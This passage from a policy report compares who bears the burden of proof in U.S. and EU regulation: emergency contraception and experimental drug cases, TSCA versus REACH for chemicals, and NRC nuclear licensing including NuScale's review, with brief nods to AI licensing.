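Sebelius, in *A Statement by U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Secretary*, accepted that the drug was safe and effective "with appropriate use". She objected that a girl who buys it off the shelf has only the label to guide her, and that Teva had not supplied enough evidence that the youngest buyers would understand and follow the label. About 10 per cent of American girls can become pregnant by the age of 11.1 years. Teva had asked for approval for every age at which girls would be able to buy the pill, but its studies did not include data on all of those ages.

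This argument is serious because finding a drug safe under a doctor's supervision does not show that it is safe without supervision. Sebelius claimed that the company had not finished proving safety for the use it wanted, not that the government could restrict a safe drug for any reason. The regulation gave her some support, since it keeps a drug on prescription until the evidence justifies an exemption. Age also had some effect in the label study for Plan B One-Step, where younger girls were significantly less likely than older ones to understand four of the six main points.

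Sebelius wrote that the data did not "conclusively establish" the case for all ages, a much higher standard of proof than the FDA normally applies to such a switch. The standard may also have been impossible to meet. Cynthia Harper, an investigator on the actual use study, told the court that very few 11-year-olds ever need emergency contraception. Even with an enormous effort, researchers would find too few to support any conclusion about the age group. The FDA had accepted similar reasoning and told Teva that it need not enrol a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13. Sebelius therefore rejected the application for lacking data that the FDA had already excused Teva from collecting. If nobody can produce the required evidence, placing the burden of proof on the company has the same effect as a permanent restriction.

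### Why the court rejected it

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". This standard usually favours the government, because the challenger has to show that the decision was unreasonable and the judge is not supposed to substitute their own view of the science. But the agency must give a reason that fits the evidence, and if it departs from its settled policy, it must acknowledge and explain the change.

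Korman first considered whose judgment deserved deference. Courts defer to the FDA on scientific questions because of its expertise, but its experts had reached the opposite conclusion from the secretary. Congress had given them the main responsibility for such decisions, and the secretary's office had delegated its own powers over drug approval to the commissioner. Korman doubted that Sebelius had the authority to overrule the agency, and held that even if she did, her decision was arbitrary, capricious and unreasonable.

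In much of his reasoning, he compared Plan B with other drugs. The FDA often relied on evidence from older patients when it approved drugs for younger ones. The government's lawyers denied that this was a fixed policy and cited a review of 166 drugs that companies had submitted for approval in children. But that review found the agency had relied at least partly on evidence of effectiveness in adults for 82.5 per cent of them.

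The FDA usually dealt with drugs that might be unsafe for young people by putting a warning on the label. Alli, a weight-loss drug, was sold over the counter with a label limiting it to adults, even though teenagers could buy it and the agency thought they needed a doctor's guidance. Korman quoted three scientists, including the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who noted that a 12-year-old could buy a lethal dose of the painkiller acetaminophen for about $11. Sebelius had not identified any harm that Plan B would do to an 11-year-old girl.

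The government did not expect perfect comprehension from adults either. About 12 per cent of Americans over 16 read so poorly that they may struggle with documents such as prescription labels, yet the FDA does not keep drugs off the shelves for that reason. In the Plan B One-Step study, between 83 and 96 per cent of the girls understood each of the six main points. On each point, girls aged 12 to 14 scored at most 10 percentage points lower than those aged 15 to 17.

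The restriction also went much further than the reason for it. Korman calculated that fewer than 200,000 girls aged 11 in the country could become pregnant, and fewer than 3 per cent of girls under 13 were sexually active. Sebelius had not questioned the evidence on girls of 13 to 16, but they still needed a prescription. Women of 17 and over had to find an open pharmacy and show identification. When researchers posing as 17-year-olds telephoned 943 pharmacies in five cities, staff wrongly told 19 per cent of callers that they were too young to obtain the drug at all. Fewer than 5 per cent of the pharmacies were open around the clock.

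Korman dealt separately with the rule that pharmacies keep the drug behind the counter. He relied on *American Pharmaceutical Association v. Weinberger* (1974), in which the FDA tried to limit sales of methadone, an opioid used to treat addiction, to certain outlets. The agency argued that "safe" meant secure from possible misuse, but the court in that case held that it meant safe when used as intended. Korman concluded that once the FDA has found a non-prescription drug safe and effective for all women who could become pregnant, it has no power to dictate where shops may sell it.

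The statute allowed the government to consider only whether buyers could use the drug safely and effectively. A defender of Sebelius might object that a decision about children and contraception involves values, and that an official who answers to the president should make it. Korman acknowledged the controversy but wrote, "The standards are the same for aspirin and for contraceptives." He thought Sebelius's real motive was political. Whether or not he was right, a law that accepts only safety reasons gives officials with other reasons an incentive to present them as doubts about safety.

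The judgment, issued on 5 April 2013, gave the FDA thirty days to lift the limits on age and place of sale. The agency could confine the change to the one-pill product if it actually believed that the one-pill and two-pill products differed significantly. Within weeks the FDA approved Plan B One-Step for buyers aged 15 and over, who still had to prove their age, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The government appealed, but in June it offered to comply for the one-pill version and withdraw the appeal. Korman (2013), again in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, accepted the offer but warned that if the FDA gave Teva three years of exclusive marketing rights, the lack of competition would keep the price too high for many poor women. Gaffney (2013) reports in *One-Step, Step One* that the FDA announced its approval for all ages on 20 June.

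The case is a limited precedent for a general presumption of access. The government dropped its appeal, so no higher court ruled on whether Korman was right. He also found bad faith and thought that the constitutional right to obtain contraceptives called for closer scrutiny than usual, so a less political refusal of a different drug might have survived. The plaintiffs still formally had to show that the decision was arbitrary. They could do so largely because the FDA had already found the drug safe, so the government needed a good reason to restrict it.

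### Drugs not yet shown to be safe and effective

Patients who want a drug before the FDA has approved it are in a much weaker position. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a patients' group sued on behalf of terminally ill people who had run out of approved treatments, seeking access to drugs that had passed Phase I trials. These are the first tests in people, usually small and meant mainly to identify side effects and a tolerable dose. The group was named after Abigail Burroughs, a student who died of cancer at 21 after trying to obtain experimental drugs.

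A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one for the group in 2006, but the full court reversed that decision eight to two the next year. Judge Thomas Griffith's majority opinion held that the Constitution protects unlisted rights only if they are deeply rooted in American history and tradition, and that a right of access to experimental drugs is not. The government therefore needed only a rational basis for its rule, and protecting patients from drugs with unknown effects was enough. Judge Judith Rogers argued in dissent that people have a fundamental right to try to save their own lives, so the government should have to show a compelling reason for restricting it.

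The majority did not accept Phase I results as a finding of safety. Those results show only that a drug is safe enough to test on more people. Until the maker proves that it is also safe enough to sell, the drug stays off the market, even for patients who will die before the trials end.

The contrast with *Tummino* suggests that in American drug law a finding of safety shifts the burden of proof. Until a drug is found safe, its maker must prove its case and patients cannot demand that the government justify the delay. After that, the FDA needs a reason to keep the drug restricted. The comparison is imperfect because the Abigail Alliance claimed a constitutional right, while the *Tummino* plaintiffs relied mainly on a statute and the FDA's own policies. Korman did not hold that people have a constitutional right to every drug the FDA has found safe.

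Congress can also change the default without a finding of safety. The Right to Try Act (2018) lets patients with life-threatening illnesses take some unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission. The patient must have exhausted approved treatments, be unable to join a clinical trial of the drug, and give written consent. The drug must have completed a Phase I trial and still be in development. This is close to what the Abigail Alliance had asked the court for, but the Act does not require companies to supply the drugs. Before the Act, the FDA already allowed about 99 per cent of requests under its own programme for such patients.

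The case for a different default is stronger for these patients than for most, because they have less to lose if a drug turns out to be harmful and may die before it is approved.

### Approved drugs with serious risks

The FDA has gained more power to restrict approved drugs since the methadone case. Under a 2007 law, it can require special safeguards, such as certification of the doctors who prescribe a drug, when the drug's benefits would not otherwise justify a serious risk. The safeguards must be proportionate to that risk and must not unduly burden patients' access. Congress thus allowed the FDA to restrict approved drugs but required it to give a safety reason.

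In October 2025 a federal district court in Hawaii applied this law to mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies. In *Purcell v. Kennedy*, the court held that the FDA had not adequately explained why it kept special restrictions on the drug in 2023. Like Korman, the judge required the FDA to give a reasoned justification for restricting an approved drug, but she left the restrictions in place while the agency reconsidered.

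States can have reasons other than safety for restricting a drug. In *GenBioPro v. Raynes* (July 2025), a maker of generic mifepristone argued that federal drug regulation overrode West Virginia's ban on most abortions. The regional federal appeals court rejected the argument 2–1, holding that Congress had not taken away the states' power to pass such a ban. On that view, FDA approval of a drug limits the restrictions that the FDA itself can impose, but does not stop a state from forbidding most uses of the drug on moral grounds.

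## Industrial chemicals under American and European law

American drug makers must prove their products safe before selling them, but for decades the makers of industrial chemicals did not have to. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) let them sell a chemical unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could show that it posed an unreasonable risk. In 2007 the European Union moved much of that burden to companies through its regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH). The two laws cover many of the same products, so comparing them is about the closest thing available to a natural experiment on the burden of proof.

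### The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976

About 62,000 chemicals were already in commercial use when EPA began its reviews in 1979. Their makers could keep selling them without supplying toxicity data, and TSCA set no deadline for EPA to examine them.

A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it began making or importing a new chemical. It had to submit any test results it already had, but it did not have to run any tests. John Stephenson, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers in *Chemical Regulation* (2009) that 85 per cent of these notices contained no health or safety test data. EPA usually had to estimate a new chemical's toxicity from that of similar molecules. After the review, the company could generally increase production or add uses without notifying EPA again, even though more people might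 then be exposed.

Companies had little reason to test voluntarily. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and testing could take more than a year. TSCA also required companies to report any data suggesting a substantial risk, so a company that ran no tests had less to report.

To restrict a chemical already on the market, EPA had to:

1. show a reasonable basis for concluding that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk;
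2. consider its benefits, the available substitutes and the economic effects of a restriction;
3. choose the least burdensome remedy that would give adequate protection;
4. support the decision with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than the "arbitrary or capricious" one that the court applied to Plan B.

EPA had to prove the danger and also justify the particular restriction. It could not impose a ban if a warning label would give enough protection.

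EPA made little use of these powers. Fourteen years after Congress passed the law, GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) reported that the agency had complete test data for only six chemicals and had not finished assessing those. By 2009 EPA had required tests on about 200 chemicals, roughly 0.3 per cent of the number in use when the reviews began. It had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976, and GAO's later *Chemical Regulation* reported the same total.

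These figures do not show how many dangerous chemicals EPA missed. Many of the untested chemicals may be harmless in ordinary use, but EPA had no good way to find out which.

### Needing evidence to obtain evidence

Before EPA could order tests, it had to find that existing data were inadequate and testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment were substantially exposed to it.

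The first of these alternatives created a circular problem. If nobody had ever tested a particular solvent, EPA might have no evidence that it was dangerous, and without such evidence it could not order the tests that would show whether it was. EPA could sometimes avoid this problem because it only had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, and a resemblance to a known poison could help show that.

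EPA could also require testing based on a chemical's quantity and exposure, without evidence of harm, but the companies held much of the information about exposure too. EPA sometimes needed one rule to make them hand over the information they had and a second to make them run new tests. Officials told GAO that a rule could take between two and ten years. A regulator that needs grounds for suspicion before it may examine an AI model faces a similar problem.

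EPA tried to avoid the slow process of issuing test rules by asking companies to supply data voluntarily. According to GAO, companies supplied test data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year, but declined to do so for more than 200 others. EPA had to issue test rules for those. Even when it obtained worrying results, it still had to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

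Outsiders could not easily fill the gap, because companies claimed confidentiality for some of the information in about 95 per cent of their notices on new chemicals. EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. This suggests that many others would also have been withdrawn if challenged, though EPA concentrated on the claims it thought most doubtful.

### The asbestos ban

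EPA had stronger evidence of danger for asbestos than for any other chemical. Asbestos resists heat and fire, and manufacturers used it in insulation, cement and vehicle brakes. Inhaling its fibres can cause lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). EPA began work on a rule in 1979 and reviewed more than 100 studies. It concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 it issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 if future lives were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

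Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges presumed the rule was valid but held that EPA still had to justify its finding of unreasonable risk. Because TSCA called for the least burdensome remedy, EPA bore a heavier burden for a ban than for any milder measure.

EPA had compared the effects of a ban with those of no further regulation under TSCA. It had considered five alternatives, but all were bans with different starting dates. The court said the agency should have begun with the mildest option and moved to stricter ones, estimating the costs and benefits of each. EPA had not done this because it believed no exposure was free of risk. The court replied that Congress had not told the agency to reduce risk to zero.

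EPA's asbestos ban failed mainly because the agency had not justified the restriction, even though few people doubted that asbestos was dangerous. TSCA thus protected a known carcinogen much as the presumption of access would protect a safe product.

#### Costs and benefits

The ban's cost per life saved also troubled the court. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. Banning asbestos shingles would cost $72 million to $106 million per life saved.

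These were among the worst figures in the rule. Dividing the total cost by 148 lives gives an average of roughly $3 million to $5.4 million per life. Most of the benefit came from brakes and similar products. The judges said they would have been tempted to uphold the ban on those products if the only dispute had been over EPA's estimates of lives and costs.

EPA counted only the lives the ban would save by 2000, which made the ban look less valuable. Asbestos diseases often appear decades after exposure, and a 20-year-old starting work in 1991 could still face dangers at work more than 30 years after EPA's calculation ended. The agency argued that the lives saved after 2000 justified the ban's high costs, but the court refused to let benefits EPA had not measured outweigh the costs it had calculated.

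#### Substitutes

EPA had refused to consider whether asbestos substitutes might also be harmful. Plastic pipe was the most likely replacement for asbestos pipe, and its manufacture uses vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. A study that EPA had commissioned did not establish whether the substitutes for asbestos brakes would be safe. The court was particularly worried about replacement brakes for older vehicles designed for asbestos brakes.

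The judges did not require EPA to find and test every possible substitute. But once the manufacturers produced credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous, EPA had to weigh that danger against the danger of asbestos. Sunstein's point that precautions can do harm therefore had legal consequences.

Some of the banned products had no adequate substitute. EPA said the ban would do no more harm than leaving them on sale, because it could grant waivers if no substitute appeared in time. The court disagreed because, even if a product stayed on sale either way, the ban would put the burden of proof on its maker, which would have to persuade EPA to grant a waiver.

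The court returned the rule to EPA for reconsideration, so the agency could have done the missing calculations and tried again. It did not, and only the bans on asbestos products that had already left the market remained in force. By 2009 EPA had not completed another restriction on an existing chemical under the same power. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long regarded TSCA as a dead letter. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the law and how much to EPA's caution. EPA officials told GAO that the costs of a regulation were usually easier to document than its benefits, which made the "least burdensome" test hard to meet.

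### REACH and its two burdens

Article 5 of REACH, *No data, no market* (2006), forbids companies to make a substance in the European Union or put it on the market there until they have registered it, where registration is required. Unlike TSCA's rules on new chemicals, this requirement also covers substances that were already in use, and the EU phased it in over eleven years. A company must register a substance if it makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year, and must supply more data as the quantity rises. This limits testing costs for small producers. Stephenson warned that high testing costs could discourage companies from developing new chemicals.

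Registration imposes a burden of production. The company must supply information about the substance's properties and its effects on health and the environment, but it can then sell the substance without waiting for an authority to declare it safe. Regulators can order more tests if they need them to evaluate the risk, so they avoid most of the circular problem that EPA faced.

Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by 2018, the last deadline for those already on the market. The European Chemicals Agency, which manages the system, examines only some of the files in depth and has often found required safety data missing. A company can usually keep selling a substance while the agency asks for the missing data. In practice, the authorities still have to find the gaps, although they don't have to prove that a substance is dangerous before asking a company to fill them.

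REACH has stricter rules for substances of very high concern, such as those for which there is scientific evidence of probable serious effects on health. Once the EU makes such a substance subject to authorisation, a company needs permission to keep using it. The company must show that it can adequately control the risk, for example by giving workers protective equipment. If it cannot, it must show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Under TSCA, by contrast, a lack of substitutes made it harder for EPA to justify a ban.

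Under its restriction procedure, the EU can limit or ban any chemical that poses an unacceptable risk, but the authorities, rather than companies, must show that the risk is unacceptable. A member state or the European Chemicals Agency prepares a file setting out the evidence, and companies can contest it. A company does not have to justify continuing to sell a registered solvent that is not subject to authorisation.

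REACH therefore combines the two burdens, although its drafters based it on the precautionary principle. Companies must always supply the basic data, but must justify continued use only for the most worrying substances.

| Matter | TSCA, 1976–2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safety data | EPA had to justify a demand for tests | The company must supply them to register |
| Chemicals already in use | Allowed unless EPA proved unreasonable risk | Allowed once registered, unless restricted or subject to authorisation |
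| Most dangerous chemicals | EPA also had to show that its remedy was the least burdensome | Under authorisation, the company must justify continued use |
| Other restrictions | The same burden on EPA | The authorities must show unacceptable risk |

In 2020, the European Commission announced plans to revise REACH. The consolidated text of October 2025, the latest listed in the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The REACH Regulation*, still provides for registration, authorisation and restriction.

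### How far the comparison goes

In about three decades, EPA issued test rules for some 200 chemicals, while companies submitted files on more than 20,000 substances in eleven years under REACH. The figures are not equivalent, since a REACH file may be incomplete and companies can sometimes use data on a similar substance instead of running a new test. But the gap is so large that companies' duty to supply data under REACH probably explains much of it.

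The comparison is less useful for judging whether people were safer. Asbestos is not good evidence for the European approach, even though the EU banned it and the United States did not. The EU adopted its general ban in 1999, eight years before REACH took effect, under an older law that put the burden on the authorities. European governments met that burden while EPA failed to, which suggests that the standard of proof and the strictness of the courts mattered too. TSCA both put the burden on EPA and set a demanding standard, so its history alone cannot show how much each mattered.

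Americans had other protections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited exposure to asbestos at work, and California restricted phthalates, a group of chemicals used to soften plastic, in toys. American consumption of asbestos peaked in the 1970s and 1980s and later fell sharply, even though the courts had overturned most of the ban. The number of TSCA restrictions is therefore a poor measure of people's exposure.

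The two systems also affect each other. A company that tests a chemical to sell it in Europe may also have to tell the EPA if it finds a serious danger. American regulators may therefore have benefited from REACH, which would make the difference between the two laws look smaller than it is.

### The 2016 reform

In 2016, Congress amended TSCA through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which removed the "least burdensome" requirement (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, 2025). EPA now considers cost only when choosing a remedy, not when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. It can also order the tests it needs for a risk evaluation without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous, which removed much of the problem of needing evidence of risk to obtain such evidence.

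Existing chemicals still stay on the market until EPA proves an unreasonable risk. The system for new chemicals moved closer to licensing, since EPA must now decide on a chemical's safety before a company can manufacture it. This made EPA's speed much more important. GAO found that between 2017 and 2022 the agency typically met the deadline for less than 10 per cent of the reviews it completed.

At a Senate hearing in March 2026, industry witness Richard Engler argued that vague wording in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) had led EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals. According to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026), he complained that these included substances mild enough for EPA's own list of safer ingredients. Michal Freedhoff, who had run EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, testified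 at the same hearing that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year.

Senators were considering a draft bill to speed up chemical reviews. According to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*, the bill would replace the requirement that a chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk" with a requirement that it "is not likely to" do so. That would lower the standard of proof for new chemicals without changing who bears the burden.

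#### Methylene chloride

The courts have continued to scrutinise EPA's bans closely. In 2019 EPA banned methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes can kill quickly, from consumer paint strippers. A federal appeals court in New York rejected challenges to that ban, Reuters reported. In 2020 the agency assessed 53 uses of the solvent and found an unreasonable risk in 47 of them. In 2022 it replaced these findings with a single finding for the chemical as a whole and stopped assuming that workers wore adequate protective equipment. In 2024 it issued a much broader rule that phased out all but 13 uses.

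On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's 2024 methylene chloride rule. The judges held that EPA must assess each use separately and take account of protective equipment where there is substantial evidence that workers wear it. Lawyers quoted in Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* noted that EPA's approach allowed it to restrict a use even if its own analysis had not found that use unreasonably risky. Assessing each use separately protects users in such cases, much as *Tummino* protected buyers of Plan B. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) describes the judgment as a possible upheaval on the scale of the asbestos decision.

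The court also objected to EPA's evidence. The agency had set a short-term exposure limit of 16 parts per million, against OSHA's 125, based on one study of twelve people. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*, the judges held that EPA had not adequately explained why it chose this study over others, and that TSCA does not authorise a precautionary approach. They also faulted the agency for not seriously considering feasible alternatives to a ban. Congress had deleted the words "least burdensome", but EPA still had to show that a ban was necessary.

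The health group Toxic-Free Future objected that the ruling would leave people exposed to a chemical that had already killed workers and consumers. Other appeals courts do not have to follow the decision, but by November EPA was considering how it affected the agency's rules on two other solvents.

#### Asbestos again

In March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, EPA issued a rule against chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still in use in the United States. The rule bans several uses in stages and adds protections for workers. Industry groups argued that limits on workplace exposure would be enough, while unions and health groups thought the rule too weak. In June 2025 EPA told a court that parts of the ban might go further than necessary and that it planned to rewrite them. It dropped the plan the next month after an outcry, and the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back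 on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025) reported that EPA would defend the rule.

The Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenges on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) explains that none of the challengers had shown in time that the rule injured them or their members, which the court required before it would hear their case. The ban therefore remains in force, but the court did not decide whether EPA had met its burden of proof.

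## Licensing nuclear reactors

Under American law, a company may not build or run a civilian power reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed it, which is the opposite of the default under TSCA. This is the best-known licensing system for a dangerous technology, and some proposals for an AI licensing agency borrow from it.

### What an applicant has to prove

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company traditionally needed a construction permit and then an operating licence. Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined licence covering both, and it can certify a design in advance so that later applicants need not prove the same points again. A full review runs roughly as follows:

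1. The applicant submits its design, its analysis of possible accidents and the supporting tests.
2. NRC staff decide whether the application is complete enough to review.
3. The staff question the applicant, audit its calculations and run some of their own.
4. An independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, examines the design.
5. People whom the plant would affect can ask for a hearing on specific objections.
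6. The NRC grants or refuses the licence.

Under the NRC's procedural rules, the burden of proof falls on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. Opponents of a plant must first raise a specific objection with some support, which is a burden of production, but the applicant must then persuade the judges.

Once a plant has its licence, the NRC must prove its case if it wants to order the owner to change the plant. Under a separate rule on "backfitting", it must usually also show that a new requirement would make an existing plant substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost. It can skip the cost test if the plant would otherwise fall below the legal minimum for safety. Much of the burden of proof therefore moves to the government once a reactor has been found safe, as it does with American medicines.

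The law requires a plant to provide at least "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the NRC must have "reasonable assurance" that it does. Neither standard requires zero risk. In *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975), a federal appeals court upheld the Maine Yankee plant's licence even though the plant would slightly increase background radiation. The next year, the same court let construction continue on a plant after its builders found an inactive geological fault underneath it, and the owner did not have to change the design (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976).

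A company may also start building before it has finished proving that its reactor is safe. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), trade unions challenged the construction permit for an experimental reactor near Detroit. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the permit because the regulator had reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run at that site without undue risk. The regulator could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied for an operating licence, and the company would lose its investment if the application failed. The reactor got its licence, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted without a dangerous release of radiation.

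A state can block a reactor even if it meets the federal safety standard. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had acted for economic reasons. The state could not have imposed the moratorium for radiation safety, which federal law reserves to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### NuScale's application

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, designed a small reactor that relies on gravity and natural circulation to cool its core, even in an emergency. Each module would produce 50 megawatts, about a twentieth of the output of a large reactor, and a plant would hold twelve modules. NuScale said that its application for design certification contained nearly 12,000 pages of technical information and that more than 800 people had worked on it over eight years.

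| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | NuScale completes its application |
| March 2017 | The NRC accepts it for review |
| August 2020 | NRC staff finish the safety review |
| September 2020 | The NRC approves the design |
| July 2022 | The commissioners vote to certify it |
| January 2023 | The NRC issues the certification rule |

NuScale expected the NRC's review of its US600 design to take 40 months. The NRC scheduled 42 months and met that schedule. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* gives the 2017 dates, and POWER Magazine reported the approval and the vote.

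NuScale said in 2020 that it had spent over $500 million and more than 2 million hours of labour compiling the information for the review of its small modular reactor design, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. Some of that went to engineering that any responsible builder would have done without regulation. The NRC's own charges were much smaller. AMS's *NuScale Completes NRC Phase One Review for SMR Design* put the staff's work in the first and most intensive phase at over 100,000 hours, which would come to less than $30 million at the NRC's rate of about $265 an hour.

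NuScale had to demonstrate that each safety feature worked and that the features worked together. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) reports that the company applied before it had finished some important tests. The staff tracked 29 "highly challenging issues", including these:

- Tests of the valves in the emergency cooling system led to numerous changes in their design.
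- The chain reaction might restart after an emergency shutdown. Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons, but it stays behind when the water boils, so condensed steam could carry too little of it back to the core.
- The flow of water in the steam generator might become unstable.

The NRC certified the design but left three questions for a later applicant to answer, including whether the steam generator tubes could withstand the unstable flow.

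NuScale said that the burden had grown from one applicant to the next without anyone considering whether the NRC staff's new demands improved safety. The NRC conceded that its reviewers did not always know how much their part of the design mattered to overall risk, and so spent too much effort on some minor points. But it found that NuScale had also caused delays by changing the design during the review. The company had asked for 60 days to answer each question, twice what the staff proposed, and still missed that target about 30 per cent of the time.

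NuScale's first customer, a group of public utilities in Utah and neighbouring states, cancelled its planned plant in November 2023. The estimated price of the power had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and too few utilities had signed up. By then NuScale had redesigned its module to produce 77 megawatts, which required a second application. The NRC approved the new design in May 2025.

### How much of the cost comes from safety rules

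American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues studied 107 plants in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) and estimated that costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design, where experience should have made construction cheaper.

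A study of why reactor costs rose divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. Some of this was due to regulation. The people who compiled the cost data blamed new safety rules and the redesign and rework that followed, as well as poor planning and low morale, but did not measure the effect of each.

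Eash-Gates and colleagues then looked at the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident. Using design drawings and labour data, they calculated how much each change in thickness, price or productivity added to the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. They used patents, journal articles and construction records to attribute these changes to broader causes. Safety checks that interrupted work on site caused about 30 per cent of the increase, and research and redesign caused roughly another 30 per cent. Most of the rest came from other losses of productivity. In a survey of workers at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27 per cent of unproductive time.

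The 30 per cent figure may understate the effect of safety rules, since engineers made some of the design changes for safety too. Assigning causes also took judgement. The containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of a whole plant's. Still, the study shows that regulation was one large cause among several, and that simpler rules alone would not have kept costs down.

IFP, a think tank that favours faster technological progress, cites an engineering firm's estimate that labour costs for nuclear construction rose 18.7 per cent a year from 1976 to 1988, while material costs rose 7.7 per cent. At those rates, labour costs would have grown nearly eightfold over twelve years and material costs about two and a half times. Over half of the labour costs went to professionals such as engineers, supervisors and quality inspectors. These figures are consistent with growth in checking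 and paperwork, but they do not show how much of the checking was worthwhile.

Japan, South Korea and China all license reactors, and since 1990 they have built them faster than the world median, so licensing does not have to make construction slow. However, few independently verified cost figures exist for these countries.

### What the safety record can show

Nobody has shown that radiation from an accident at an American commercial nuclear plant has killed a member of the public. The worst accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, melted about half of a reactor's core but released little radioactivity, and most later studies found no clear effect on people's health.

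The good safety record of American reactors does not show how many accidents licensing prevented. Owners have their own reasons to be careful, since an accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars. Inspection and operator training also continue long after a plant gets its licence. There is no similar fleet of unlicensed American reactors for comparison.

Serious accidents are also too rare for us to measure the risk precisely from the record. American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without a large release of radiation. If the true chance of one were 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, the probability of a clean record this long would be about 64 per cent. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the probability would be about 96 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with both levels of risk.

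Foreign accidents suggest what design rules can achieve. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment building of the kind the NRC requires. The NuScale review gives more direct evidence, because NRC staff and the company dealt with specific dangers before anyone built a plant. But NuScale found some of the problems in its own tests and might have fixed them without a regulator.

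### The regulator's incentives

Like officials who review medicines, the NRC can expect more blame for an accident than for a delay, even if a utility burns coal during the delay. Critics argue that this makes the agency too cautious. President Trump adopted the criticism in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). According to the order, the NRC tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without proper regard for the cost, and charging applicants by the hour rewarded it for working slowly.

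According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation. These figures exaggerate the NRC's role in the decline. By its own count, the NRC has completed reviews of combined licences for 14 new reactors since the mid-1990s. Utilities have finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for more than double the original estimate of $14 billion. They abandoned another two licensed reactors in South Carolina in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

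The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Mazuzan and Walker's official history describes the agency's persistent effort to protect the public without rules that would impede the industry's growth. Many critics doubted that one agency could do both jobs. Congress worried that regulation was too lenient, and in 1974 it separated the two roles by creating the NRC.

Defenders of strict review also argue that nuclear power depends on public trust, because an accident at one plant can close many others. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan eventually shut down all its reactors, at least for a time, and Germany closed eight and set a date for closing the rest. The whole industry may therefore benefit from reviews that an applicant would rather avoid. This is a good reason to look hard for serious dangers, but it does little to justify long reviews of minor points,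 such as those the NRC's staff admitted to in NuScale's case.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Act also set a 25-month deadline for decisions on certain applications. The executive order of May 2025 went further, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted, giving the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate any new reactor. The NRC must decide within a year on an application to keep an existing reactor running. The order also told the NRC to rewrite its regulations by November 2026, cut staff and weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

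| Change | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| New licensing route for all types of reactor, known as Part 53 | Final since March |
| Use of data from government demonstration reactors | Final since October |
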